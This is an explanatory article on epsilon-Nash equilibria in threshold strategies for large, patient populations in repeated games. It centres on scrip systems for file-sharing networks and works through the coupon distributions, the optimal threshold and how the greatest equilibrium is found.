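# Approximate equilibria in threshold strategies in large discounted repeated games

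## What is an approximate equilibrium in threshold strategies?

In a repeated game, the same players play a game over and over, so what someone does today can change how the others behave tomorrow. Game theorists use repeated games to study cooperation that no outside authority enforces, such as firms keeping prices high, neighbours draining a shared meadow, or users of a file-sharing network uploading files as well as downloading them. A strategy for such a game can depend on everything that has happened so far, but a threshold strategy only switches between two actions when a single number crosses a fixed value k.

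The clearest result about such strategies in large populations concerns scrip, an artificial currency that can only buy service inside the system. Computer scientists have proposed scrip for file-sharing networks to prevent free riding, where users take files but provide none. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2015), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, model a population in which a favour costs one coupon and people can earn coupons only by doing favours for others. If the population is large enough and its members patient enough, everyone can follow a rule of the form "work only while holding fewer than k coupons", and no one could gain more than a tiny amount by switching to any other strategy.

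### Rounds, patience and payoffs

The stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat, and N is the number of players. The scrip model began with Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*. In each round, a randomly chosen player wants a service. Each of the other players is able to provide it with some probability (not everyone has every file), and those who are able choose whether to volunteer. A randomly chosen volunteer provides the service and loses a little utility, while the requester gains more and hands over one coupon. A requester with no coupons gets no service. Because balances carry over from round to round, the players are not strictly repeating one identical game, but the vocabulary of repeated games fits well enough.

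Players care less about later payoffs than about immediate ones. A payoff that arrives one unit of time later has weight δ, a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor, a payoff two units later has weight δ², and so on. A patient player has a δ near 1 and therefore a small discount rate, 1 − δ. Some models treat δ as the probability that the game continues for another round, which gives the same weights.

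The discounted sum of a steady stream of payoffs grows without limit as δ approaches 1, which makes it awkward to compare players who differ in patience. Theorists therefore multiply the sum by 1 − δ:

normalized payoff = (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀, u₁ and so on are the payoffs of successive periods. A player who gets 3 in every period has a normalized payoff of exactly 3, whatever δ is. A single windfall of 3 in the first period, with nothing afterwards, comes to 3(1 − δ), or 0.03 at δ = 0.99. So patient players care about what they get on a lasting basis and hardly at all about one-off gains and losses. A good deal of the theory rests on that.

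The scrip model also has to adjust the discount factor for the size of the population. Only one player makes a request in each round, so players in a larger population wait more rounds for a turn, and discounting every round by δ would make them worse off for no real reason. Kash and colleagues avoid this by letting a round take less time as the population grows. In the simplest case, the discount factor per round is 1 − (1 − δ)/N. With δ = 0.9 and N = 1,000, that is 0.9999 per round, or about 0.905 over the thousand rounds in which a player makes one request on average. A player whose every request succeeds then gets the same payoff in a population of any size.

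### What two patient players can sustain

A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When they play once, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0).

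Now let them play forever, and suppose that each cooperates until someone defects and from then on defects permanently. A player who keeps to this rule gets 3 in every period. A player who breaks it gets 5 once and 1 ever after, for a normalized payoff of

5(1 − δ) + 1·δ = 5 − 4δ

Keeping to the rule is a best reply when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a player who defects gets 1.4 instead of 3.

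The value 0.5 depends on the pattern of play as well as the game. Suppose the players instead take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. The player whose turn it is to cooperate receives 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth 5δ/(1 + δ). Defecting instead is worth 1. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium for any δ of at least 0.25, although it gives the players less on average than steady cooperation does.

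The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it, generalizes the example. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a standard statement. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player down. In the prisoner's dilemma above it is 1, since a player can always defect. The theorem covers any payoffs that the stage game can produce, directly or as an average over outcomes, and that give each player more than the minimax value. If the players discount the future little enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs. In the proof, as in the example, everyone plays the agreed actions until someone deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to the minimax value forever, which outweighs any momentary gain.

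This leaves many equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible equilibrium payoffs include 3 for each player, 1.1 for each, and 4 for one player and 1.5 for the other (they alternate between both cooperating and letting the first player defect alone). The theorem describes which payoffs patient players can sustain in equilibrium, but doesn't predict which ones they will get.

Punishing forever can also hurt the punishers, in which case the threat is empty, as Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) point out in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the stage game, so once the punishment has begun neither player wants to stop it alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it remains an equilibrium after every possible history. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that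 the folk theorem holds under this stricter requirement for two players, and for more than two under a condition that makes it possible to reward the punishers.

### One game at a time

All of this holds the number of players fixed. The theorist chooses a game with N players and the payoffs to sustain, then finds how close to 1 the discount factor must be. Recent work keeps this order. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, places the players on a network where each sees only their immediate neighbours' moves. If the network stays connected when any one player is removed, then, under a mild condition on payoffs, there is a critical discount factor below 1 for each target payoff, and some equilibrium achieves that payoff whenever the discount factor is above the critical value.

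Benso's folk theorem covers any number of players, but it does not imply that the same δ works for every number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the critical value of δ in some game were 1 − 1/N. This is below 1 for every N, so the theorem would hold for every N, but players with δ = 0.99 could cooperate only in groups of up to 100. If the critical value were 0.5 for every N, group size would not matter. The theorem is compatible with both cases, so it does not determine what happens when N and δ change together.

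Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) argue in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that the standard analysis, which lets δ approach 1 with everything else fixed, misses players who are patient but not patient relative to the population size. They compare the two using the product (1 − δ)N. Under random pairwise matching with 11 players, for example, a player waits 10 periods on average to meet a given opponent again, and at δ = 0.99 a payoff 10 periods away has 90 percent of the weight of a payoff today. With 1,001 players, the average wait is 1,000 periods, and a payoff that far away has only about 0.00004 of the weight. A player with this δ is therefore patient in the small population but, with respect to any one opponent, extremely impatient in the large one.

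### Settling for nearly the best

The scrip result requires both a large N and a δ close to 1, and the equilibrium it yields is approximate. A player's strategy is an ε-best reply to the other players' strategies if no other strategy would raise the player's payoff by more than ε. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. It is an ε-Nash equilibrium if every strategy in it is an ε-best reply to the rest. When ε = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

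Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma above have δ = 0.45, which makes them slightly too impatient for permanent punishment to deter them from defecting. Keeping to the rule still yields 3. The best deviation is to defect at once and go on defecting, which yields 5 − 4 × 0.45 = 3.2. Since a player can gain at most 0.2 by deviating, the rule is a 0.2-best reply to itself, though not an exact best reply, and the pair of strategies is a 0.2-Nash equilibrium.

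Kash and colleagues give practical reasons for accepting the weaker notion. Their model lets a player use the entire history of the game, including every other player's current wealth, which no real user would know. Even with all that information, a player could gain at most ε over one who looks only at their own balance. The threshold rule is also easy to play, and a designer can make it the software's default, which users would have little reason to change. This last point assumes that finding and running a better strategy takes more effort than a gain of ε is worth.

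*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) argues that because nobody knows the payoffs of a real situation exactly, an analyst who does not want to overlook any equilibrium of the real game should look for ε-equilibria of the model. A profile of strategies without randomization is an ε-Nash equilibrium if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of some game whose payoffs are within ε/2 of the original ones. Such a game can be constructed by raising each player's payoff from the profile by ε/2 and lowering the payoff from every unilateral deviation by ε/2, which eliminates any gain of ε or less from deviating.

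A small ε does not guarantee that the original game, rather than a nearby one, has an exact equilibrium resembling the approximate one. The blog post *nash equilibrium for sparse games part deux* (2009) compares this to finding a root of a polynomial, where a point that gives a value close to zero need not be close to a root. For example, x² + 0.0001 is almost zero at x = 0 but has no real root.

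Mailath and colleagues give an example simplified from work by the economist Roy Radner. Two players play a prisoner's dilemma a known, finite number of times. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. The only Nash equilibrium outcome is defection in every period. But suppose both players cooperate until someone defects. For δ close enough to 1, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last period, for a gain of 1. If δ = 0.95 and the last period is 100 periods away, that gain has a discounted value of about 0.006 at the start. Cooperation in every period is therefore an ε-equilibrium outcome for any ε above that value.

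When the last period arrives, however, the player stands to gain 1 rather than 0.006. Mailath and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard that measures each gain at the moment of the deviation. By that standard, only permanent defection qualifies for any ε below 1. This problem is less serious in a scrip system, which has no last round, and Kash and colleagues add that their equilibria are also approximately subgame perfect.

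Patience does loosen the requirement in another way. A one-off loss of size L counts for only (1 − δ)L, so a player with δ = 0.999 could lose 10 units of payoff once and still be within 0.01 of the best possible result. But an ε-equilibrium among very patient players still excludes a lasting gain. If a player could do better by 0.1 in every period by never working, that gain would count as 0.1 however patient the player was.

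### What the threshold counts

Theorists attach thresholds to quite different quantities, and a result about one kind of threshold need not carry over to another.

In a public goods game, each player decides whether to cooperate by paying for something that benefits the whole group. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) describes a family of rules, T_k, under which a player cooperates if at least k of the other N − 1 players cooperated in the previous round, and defects otherwise. In a group of five, a player using T_0 always cooperates, a player using T_4 cooperates only if all four others did, and a player using T_5 always defects, since there are only four others. These rules extend tit-for-tat, the two-player strategy of copying the opponent's last move, and they require everyone to know how many people cooperated.

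Players often see only a rough public summary of what everyone did. Firms in a cartel may observe the market price but not each other's output, and a team may know how many tasks succeeded but not who made an effort. They can still agree to punish everyone, for instance with a price war, when the summary falls below some level. Sugaya and Wolitzky call a rule a tail test if it punishes all players when the number of good outcomes falls below a threshold. Bad luck can also trigger the punishment, which becomes a serious weakness in large groups.

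In a scrip system, the threshold applies to a player's own balance, and players don't need to monitor or punish each other. Kash and colleagues write s_k for the strategy of volunteering exactly when the requester has a coupon to pay with and the player holds fewer than k coupons. Players work because someone who never does soon has nothing to spend, but discounting gives them a reason to stop at k. A player with few coupons risks running out during a streak of requests, while a player with many won't spend the next one until much later and is better off delaying the work. Players with different costs or needs can have different thresholds.

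If everyone uses a threshold of zero (s_0), nobody ever volunteers. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by earning a coupon that nobody will accept. The equilibria of interest have k above zero. In those, a player's best threshold depends on the competition for work, which depends on how many other players are currently below their own thresholds.

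## Where does the money end up when everyone follows a threshold?

A player deciding whether to work needs to know how many others can afford to pay for a service and how many want the job of providing it. Both numbers depend on who holds the coupons, so the analysis of the scrip game first takes the thresholds as given and works out how the coupons end up distributed. In a large population of similar players, the distribution settles into a pattern that depends only on the average amount of money, m, and the thresholds.

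### Costs, benefits and player types

In each round of the scrip game, one randomly chosen volunteer serves the requester in exchange for a coupon. The volunteer loses α in utility and the requester gains γ. Since γ is larger than α, every trade creates a surplus of γ − α.

In the original version by Friedman and colleagues, all players are alike and γ equals 1. Kash and colleagues allow a finite number of player types. A type specifies α, γ and the discount factor δ, along with three numbers that affect how often a player trades. The first, β, is the probability of being able to serve in a given round. The second, ρ, is how often the player makes requests relative to the average, so the chance of being the requester is ρ/N. The third, χ, is the player's relative chance of being chosen after volunteering, which might be high for someone with a fast connection.

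For simplicity, the model assumes that a player's ability to serve in one round is independent of other rounds and other players, though Kash and colleagues concede that someone who lacks a file today probably still lacks it tomorrow. It also assumes that the requester cannot choose the provider, that the number of coupons volunteers hold does not affect who is selected, and that the price is always one coupon.

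### Why the discount factor depends on N

The discount factor per round, 1 − (1 − δ)/N, follows from the requirement that a player whose requests always succeed should be equally well off in a population of any size. Write δ_N for the unknown factor and take a player with ρ = 1. This player makes a request with probability 1/N in each round, so the expected benefit per round is γ/N and the discounted total is

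(γ/N)(1 + δ_N + δ_N² + …) = γ / (N(1 − δ_N))

The total is independent of N only if N(1 − δ_N) is a constant. Kash and colleagues also require δ_N to equal δ when N = 1, which makes the constant 1 − δ. Solving for δ_N gives 1 − (1 − δ)/N, and no other factor meets both requirements. The total is then γ/(1 − δ), and the normalized payoff is exactly γ. (They build large populations by copying a base group. If that group has more than one member, the number of copies takes the place of N in the discount factor.)

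Friedman and colleagues used δ^(1/N), the discount factor per round when each round lasts 1/N of a unit of time. Under this convention, at δ = 0.9, the player's total is 9.54γ in a population of 10 and 9.49γ in a population of 1,000, rather than 10γ in both. The discrepancy in normalized payoffs disappears as δ approaches 1, so the main results hold under either convention.

### Following the coupons

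Suppose every player uses the same fixed threshold k. An allocation lists how many coupons each player holds. The current allocation determines who can pay and who is willing to work, and therefore how likely each possible allocation is in the next round. The sequence of allocations is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state.

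Suppose three players, Ann, Bob and Cal, have three coupons between them, use a threshold of 2 and can always serve. If none of them starts with more than 2 coupons, there are seven possible allocations: one coupon each, or 2, 1 and 0 in any of six orders. In one of these, Ann has 2, Bob has 1 and Cal has none.

- With probability 1/3, Ann makes the request. Bob and Cal both volunteer and are equally likely to get the job, so Ann pays Bob with probability 1/6 and Cal with probability 1/6.
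- With probability 1/3, Bob makes the request. Ann is at her threshold and doesn't volunteer, so Bob pays Cal.
- With probability 1/3, Cal makes the request but cannot pay, and nothing changes.

Each of these moves is exactly as likely as its reverse. If Ann pays Cal, all three have one coupon, and Cal then pays Ann with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If Bob pays Cal, Cal has one coupon and Ann still has two, and Cal pays Bob back with probability 1/3.

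This works for any number of players who have the same β, ρ and χ. Suppose player i pays player j. Before the payment j was below the threshold, and after it i is below the threshold, having just spent a coupon. Everyone else holds the same amount as before and makes the same decision. So j faced the same competition for i's request as i would now face for j's. If W players are willing to do the job, the move has probability

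(1/N) × (1 − (1 − β)^W) / W

in both directions: the right player makes the request, at least one willing player is able to serve, and the right one of the W gets the job.

All allocations are therefore equally likely in the long run. If they are equally likely in one round, a move from any allocation to another is as likely as the reverse move, so they remain equally likely in the next round. No other long-run outcome is possible, because play can lead from any allocation to any other. If the current allocation differs from some target, at least one player has more than in the target and another has less, and the first can pay the second. Kash and colleagues also check that with three or more players the chain cannot get stuck in a cycle of fixed length. So in the long run Ann, Bob and Cal are in each of the seven allocations a seventh of the time, wherever they started.

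All this requires m to be smaller than k. Otherwise everyone eventually reaches the threshold and stops volunteering. Players may start with more than k coupons, since they spend the excess and never earn it back.

The limits on balances, zero at the bottom and k at the top, guarantee that the system settles down. Sentenac, Yang and Yu (2026), in *When do token systems stabilize?*, study systems without either limit, where players can go into debt and nobody stops working. They cite an earlier result that if both requester and provider are picked at random, the expected time for all balances to return to zero is infinite. Picking two candidates at random and giving the job to the one with fewer tokens is enough to make it finite. Their own results show that this stability can be lost when players can serve only some of the others. In one example, four players can each trade only with a fifth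 in the centre (or serve themselves). As a group, the four make 100 out of every 125 requests, but at least one of them is a candidate provider for only 99, so the group's debt keeps growing. With three outer players instead of four, the system is stable.

### Nearly all allocations look alike

The wealth distribution, meaning the share of players who hold each amount, matters to a player deciding whether to work, but which individuals are rich does not. All allocations are equally likely, but some wealth distributions are more likely than others because many more allocations produce them. Ann, Bob and Cal have equal wealth in only one of the seven allocations, so their wealth is unequal six sevenths of the time, even though the rules don't favour inequality.

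Kash and colleagues illustrate this with a system of only two coupons. With 1,000 players, there are 1,000 ways to give both coupons to the same player and 499,500 ways to give them to two different players, so one player would hold both only about 0.2 percent of the time.

With more coupons, the imbalance becomes enormous. Let dᵢ be the share of players holding i coupons. The number of allocations that produce these shares grows roughly like e^(N·H), where H is the entropy of the distribution:

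H = −(d₀ ln d₀ + d₁ ln d₁ + … + d_k ln d_k)

Because N multiplies H in the exponent, a small difference in entropy greatly changes the number of allocations when N is large. Suppose 1,000 players have an average of 2 coupons and a threshold of 5. They might be spread evenly over the balances from 0 to 4, with 200 players at each, or there might be 247, 207, 174, 146, 123 and 103 players at the balances from 0 to 5. Both distributions use exactly 2,000 coupons, but about 10⁵⁹ times as many allocations produce the second, which has the highest entropy, up to rounding.

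Kash and colleagues prove that there is a distribution d* such that, for any ε > 0, in every sufficiently large population, the probability that the actual distribution is within ε of d* exceeds 1 − ε in any given round after enough rounds have passed. They measure distance by the sum of the squared differences between the shares. Large departures must still happen eventually, since every allocation recurs, but they are so rare that nobody would expect to see one even in a moderately large system. The theorem doesn't specify how large the population must be or how many rounds are enough, so the researchers use simulations to examine both.

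### The case of two coupons each and a threshold of five

A short argument gives the shape of d* when players have the same β, ρ and χ. Let Nᵢ be the number of players holding i coupons. Take two players who both hold i and move one coupon between them, so that one has i − 1 and the other i + 1. This leaves the total amount of money alone and multiplies the number of matching allocations by about

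Nᵢ² / (Nᵢ₋₁ × Nᵢ₊₁)

At the most likely distribution, neither this change nor its reverse can increase the number of allocations, so the ratio must be about 1. That means Nᵢ₊₁/Nᵢ is the same for every i. Calling this common ratio λ, the share of players with i coupons is

dᵢ = λⁱ / (1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵏ)

The average balance has to equal m, which determines λ. For m = 2 and k = 5 the condition is

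(λ + 2λ² + 3λ³ + 4λ⁴ + 5λ⁵) / (1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + λ⁴ + λ⁵) = 2

and the solution is λ ≈ 0.840. About 24.7 percent of the players then have no coupons, and about 10.3 percent are at the threshold. Since requests come from rich and poor players equally often, about a quarter of all requests fail because the requester cannot pay. Very few fail for lack of a volunteer in a large population. Even if each player can meet only 1 percent of requests, a thousand willing players can between them meet more than 99.99 percent.

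Comparison with a model that has no threshold shows what the threshold contributes. In Lanchier's (2017) *Rigorous proof of the Boltzmann-Gibbs distribution of money on connected graphs*, a random player is chosen at each step and gives one dollar to another player, if the chosen player has any. As before, all allocations are equally likely in the long run and the shares fall by a constant ratio. For a large population this ratio is m/(m + 1), or 2/3 at m = 2.

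| Coupons held | Threshold of 5 | No threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| more than 5 | none | 8.8% |

Without a threshold, some players accumulate coupons and more of the others have nothing. The constant ratio also depends on players spending at a rate unrelated to their wealth. In a second model, Lanchier makes each dollar equally likely to be spent next, so richer players spend more often. This produces a Poisson distribution, under which only 13.5 percent of players would have nothing at m = 2.

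The shares can also stay level or rise with wealth. When m is half of k, λ equals 1 and all balances from 0 to k are equally common. With m = 3 and k = 5, λ is about 1.19 and the shares in the column for the threshold of 5 appear in reverse order, so 10.3 percent of players have nothing and 24.7 percent are at the threshold. How much money a designer should issue is a separate question, since players would change their thresholds in response.

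### What λ means for a single player

Besides making the average come out right, λ describes the market that each player faces. It is the ratio of a player's chance of earning a coupon in a round, when below the threshold, to their chance of being the requester. In the example with m = 2 and k = 5, 75.3 percent of players have a coupon to spend, so a round produces 0.753 paid jobs on average. The 89.7 percent of players who are below the threshold compete for these jobs. With N = 1,000, that is 897 players, each with a chance of about 0.00084 of earning a coupon. The chance of being the requester is 0.001, so λ is 0.84.

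The match is exact apart from the effect of a single player on the totals, which is negligible in a large population. The share of players with at least one coupon is λ times the share below the threshold, because each balance from 1 to k is λ times as common as the balance just below it. So

λ = (1 − d₀) / (1 − d_k) = chance to earn / chance to spend

where the first chance is that of a player who volunteers and the second that of a player who has a coupon. A λ below 1 means that opportunities to earn are scarcer than occasions to spend, and balances tend to drift down until they hit zero. In Lanchier's first model everyone is always willing to receive money, so d_k drops out of the formula and λ is simply the share of players who are not broke, 2/3 in the example.

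### When players differ

The symmetry between a move and its reverse holds even when players differ in α, γ, δ and their thresholds. Costs, benefits and patience affect the wealth distribution only through the threshold each player chooses. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, give an example with 1,000 players and m = 4. Serving costs 70 percent of the players three times as much as it costs the other 30 percent. The higher-cost players use a threshold of 13 and the rest use 20, but both groups share the same λ of about 0.83. The number of players at each balance therefore falls by 17 percent with each additional coupon up to 13. At 14 coupons, where only the second group remains, it drops to about a quarter of its previous level, and then it falls by 17 percent per coupon again. If there are only a few types of player, someone who could see the balances but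 not the players' software could read the thresholds off a graph.

Differences in β, ρ and χ do break the symmetry. If i pays j, the probability of the move is proportional to ρᵢβⱼχⱼ, while that of the reverse is proportional to ρⱼβᵢχᵢ. Kash and colleagues combine the three numbers into one,

ω = βχ/ρ

which is large for players who can often serve, get chosen easily and seldom make requests. The long-run probability of an allocation is then proportional to the product of ω^x over all players, where x is each player's balance. Allocations that put coupons in the hands of high-ω players are more likely. (The formula treats i and j as facing identical competition. This is exact if everyone has the same χ and otherwise a close approximation when there are many volunteers.)

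Because allocations now have different weights, counting them is no longer enough, and relative entropy replaces entropy. Let q(t, i) be a reference distribution proportional to ω_tⁱ, where t is the type and i the balance. The relative entropy of a distribution d with respect to q is the sum of

d(t, i) ln( d(t, i) / q(t, i) )

over all types and balances. It measures how far d departs from q. The distribution d* to which the system converges is the one with the smallest relative entropy among those with the right proportion of each type and an average balance of m. If all players have the same ω and the same threshold, q is uniform and this amounts to maximizing ordinary entropy. In general, if type t makes up a fraction f_t of the population and uses the threshold k_t,

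d*(t, i) = f_t (λω_t)ⁱ / (1 + λω_t + … + (λω_t)^(k_t))

with one value of λ for the whole population, again chosen to make the average balance m. For a player of type t, the ratio of earning to spending opportunities is λω_t.

Suppose half of the players can serve twice as often as the other half, and everything else is as before, with m = 2 and a threshold of 5 for everyone. Setting ω to 1 for the less able half and 2 for the more able half gives λ ≈ 0.57. The less able players have about 0.57 chances to earn for every chance to spend. They hold 1.1 coupons on average, and 44 percent of them have none. The more able players have 1.14 chances to earn for every chance to spend and hold 2.9 coupons on average, and only 12 percent of them have none. In a large population these ratios barely change from round to round, so a player considering a different threshold can treat them as fixed.

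## Why is a threshold close to the best reply, and how is an equilibrium found?

Because the chances of earning and spending are effectively fixed, choosing a strategy is a decision problem for one person. Kash and colleagues find that the best solution is a threshold, and then look for thresholds that are still best when everybody uses them.

### One player's problem

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which a decision maker has some control over the moves. Here the state is the player's balance, s, and the only decision in each round is whether to volunteer when someone who can pay wants a service. Two probabilities determine what happens next:

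- p_d is the chance that the player makes a request, which moves the balance down by one unless it is already zero. For a player with average needs, p_d = 1/N.
- p_u is the chance that a willing player earns a coupon. Someone else with a coupon must make a request, and the player must win the job from the other volunteers. This comes to λω times p_d, or simply λ/N when all players are alike.

The player gains γ from each service bought and loses α from each job done. The process assumes that a requester who can pay always finds a volunteer, which is nearly certain in a large population, and that players with a coupon spend it whenever they can. The second assumption looks harmless because of a result in *Designing Practicable Distributed Exchange for Online Communities*, where Xu, van der Schaar and Zame (2011) study a similar token system in which players may choose not to ask for service.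 In every equilibrium with trade that they consider robust, players ask whenever they have a token.

Let u(s) be the expected discounted payoff of a player who holds s coupons and makes the best decisions from then on, and let δ_N again be the discount factor per round. Volunteering in the current round makes a difference only if the player gets the job, which happens with probability p_u. The player then pays α at once and starts the next round with s + 1 coupons instead of s. The expected gain from volunteering is therefore

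p_u [δ_N (u(s+1) − u(s)) − α]

The player should work exactly when having one more coupon from the next round on is worth at least α, so the past affects this decision only through that value.

### Why the next coupon is worth less than the last

If the value of one more coupon falls as the balance grows, then working stops being worthwhile at some balance and never becomes worthwhile again above it. That is a threshold strategy. What needs proof is that u(s+2) − u(s+1) is never larger than u(s+1) − u(s), or equivalently that

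u(s) + u(s+2) ≤ 2u(s+1)

Kash and colleagues prove this with an imitation argument. A version of it compares two pairs of players. In the first pair, a poor player with s coupons and a rich player with s + 2 both play optimally. In the second, two middling players have s + 1 coupons each. All four want services at the same moments and get the same opportunities to work. The first middling player copies the poor player's decisions, and the second copies the rich player's.

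For a while, both pairs do the same work and receive the same services. The first middling player stays one coupon ahead of the poor player, and the second stays one coupon behind the rich player. One of two things can then happen.

The poor player may work while the rich one rests, until only one coupon separates them. The first middling player then has as many coupons as the rich player, and the second has as many as the poor player. From then on, the first copies the rich player and the second copies the poor player, so fortunes stay identical within each pair.

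Otherwise, the poor player may want a service and have nothing to pay with. The first middling player still has the extra coupon and gains γ. The second middling player also misses a service, but only later, when the rich player spends their last coupon. Because the gain comes before the loss, its discounted value is greater, and the middling pair does better. The middling pair does no worse in either case, which proves the inequality.

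### The last coupon worth earning

The same kind of comparison shows where the threshold lies. Take a player with κ − 1 coupons who has the chance to do a job. One version of this player takes the job and from then on works whenever the balance is below κ. The other declines and works whenever the balance is below κ − 1. With the same luck, they work at the same moments, and the first stays one coupon ahead until they want a service when the second has no coupons. The first then pays for the service with their last coupon, which leaves both with none.

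The κ-th coupon therefore costs α now and buys one additional service, worth γ, at the moment when a player who started with κ coupons runs out. Let J(κ) be the number of rounds until that moment. The best threshold is the largest κ for which

α ≤ γ · E[δ_N^J(κ)]

where E stands for the average over all the ways luck could turn out. This average falls as κ rises, since a larger balance takes longer to spend. (The published proof describes it as rising, but that is a slip, and the condition works because it falls.) If the two sides happen to be exactly equal, κ and κ − 1 are equally good.

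### Is the fifth coupon worth the work?

Suppose that in the population with an average of two coupons each, everyone else uses a threshold of 5, so λ is about 0.84. Let δ be 0.95, and let each player make one request per unit of time on average. Suppose also that doing a job lowers a player's utility by 55 percent of the amount that receiving a service adds, so α = 0.55γ.

Write v(i) for the expected discount when the player holds i coupons and works below κ. Once the coupons have gone there is nothing left to wait for, so v(0) = 1. In a large population the other values satisfy

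(1 − δ + 1 + λ) v(i) = v(i−1) + λ v(i+1) for balances between 0 and κ

(1 − δ + 1) v(κ) = v(κ−1) at the threshold

The player spends at rate 1 and earns at rate λ, except at the threshold, where earning stops. For κ = 1 this gives v(1) = 1/1.05 = 0.952. For κ = 2 the two equations give v(1) = 1/1.09 = 0.917 and v(2) = 0.917/1.05 = 0.874. Continuing in the same way, and calculating the average waiting times alongside:

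| κ | Average time until a player starting with κ runs out | Expected discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 0.594 |
| 6 | 16.2 | 0.512 |

The fifth coupon is worth 0.594γ, more than its cost of 0.55γ, but the sixth is worth only 0.512γ. So the best reply to a population that uses a threshold of 5 is also a threshold of 5. If all players have these costs and this patience, each player's best reply is to keep using that threshold. The same holds for any cost between 0.512γ and 0.594γ.

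More patient players want to save many more coupons. In the same population, a player with δ = 0.9 would stop working at 3 coupons, and one with δ = 0.99 would stop at 15.

The calculation does not include the population size N, because the discount factor per round already adjusts for it. A player's best threshold is therefore the same among ten thousand people as among a million. N does affect how closely the real game follows the idealized problem.

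### How best replies depend on other players

A player's best threshold depends on the thresholds the other players use. If the others raise theirs, more of them volunteer for each job, and there are fewer jobs because more of them are broke. λ falls, so the player earns less often and runs out of coupons sooner. Each coupon in reserve is then likely to be needed earlier, which makes it worth more, so the player's best threshold rises or stays the same.

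Economists call this strategic complementarity, which means that when some players do more of something, the others want to do more of it too. Here is the whole pattern for the example, still with m = 2, δ = 0.95 and α = 0.55γ.

| Threshold of all other players | λ | Players with no coupons | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | none | none in the long run for 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 12% | 3 |
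| 4 | 1.00 | 20% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 25% | 5 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 28% | 5 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 29% | 6 |
| no limit | 0.67 | 33% | 6 |

The first row covers cases where work stops because the threshold is no higher than the average balance. Coupons then buy nothing, so the best reply is never to work. For the same reason, "nobody works" remains an equilibrium however patient the players are.

### Starting from "always volunteer"

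An equilibrium is a threshold, or a list of thresholds when there are several types of player, that is its own best reply, also called a fixed point. A useful one exists by Tarski's theorem, which says that a function that preserves order in this way has a greatest and a least fixed point, the least here being "nobody works".

The greatest equilibrium is easy to find by starting with everybody always volunteering and repeatedly computing the best reply to each result until the strategy stops changing. In the example, the best reply to "always volunteer" is a threshold of 6, the best reply to 6 is 5, and the best reply to 5 is 5, so the search ends at 5.

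Repeatedly taking best replies, starting from always volunteering, always leads to a fixed point. The first step can't raise the threshold, since no threshold is higher than always volunteering. Because best replies preserve order, no later step can raise it either. Thresholds are whole numbers and the amount of money is finite, so the sequence must stop changing. It stops at the highest fixed point, because every fixed point is at or below the starting value, and taking best replies on both sides preserves that order at every step.

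The sequence can still fall to zero, as it does when δ = 0.9 and everything else in the example is unchanged. The best reply to "always volunteer" is then 3, the best reply to 3 is 2, and with a threshold of 2 nobody works in the long run. No threshold above zero is the best reply to itself at δ = 0.9, but a threshold of 3 is at δ = 0.91.

Kash and colleagues show that enough patience always prevents the collapse by considering a threshold just above the average amount of money, which is m rounded up, plus one (3 in the example). With everyone else at that threshold, there is some work to do and some money to pay for it. As δ approaches 1, the delay before a coupon is spent matters less, so the expected discount approaches 1 and the value of the coupon approaches γ. Since γ is greater than α, a sufficiently patient player wants a threshold higher than 3. The downward sequence therefore can't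 pass below 3, because it starts above 3 and every step preserves the order.

### What the main theorem says

The full theorem allows for several types of player, with a single threshold for each type. For any finite set of types in fixed proportions, any average amount of money m, and any ε greater than zero, there is a population size N* above which the following holds. For each population size N, there is a critical discount factor below 1, and if every type's δ exceeds it, some set of thresholds under which people do work is an ε-Nash equilibrium. There is a greatest such equilibrium, in which every type's threshold is at least as high as in any other.

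The population must first be large enough, and how patient its members must be may then depend on its size.

The ε arises because the chances of earning and spending are constant in the decision problem but fluctuate in the game, where they may also start far from their usual values. Kash and colleagues show that a threshold that is optimal in the decision problem is within ε of optimal in the game, even compared with strategies that use the whole history.

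The proof shows that these thresholds are the greatest only among exact fixed points of the idealized best replies. An ε-equilibrium can have higher thresholds. If everyone in the example used a threshold of 6, the best reply would be 5, but a player who stuck with 6 would lose less than 0.01γ in normalized payoff once wealth had settled, so 6 is also acceptable for an ε of that size.

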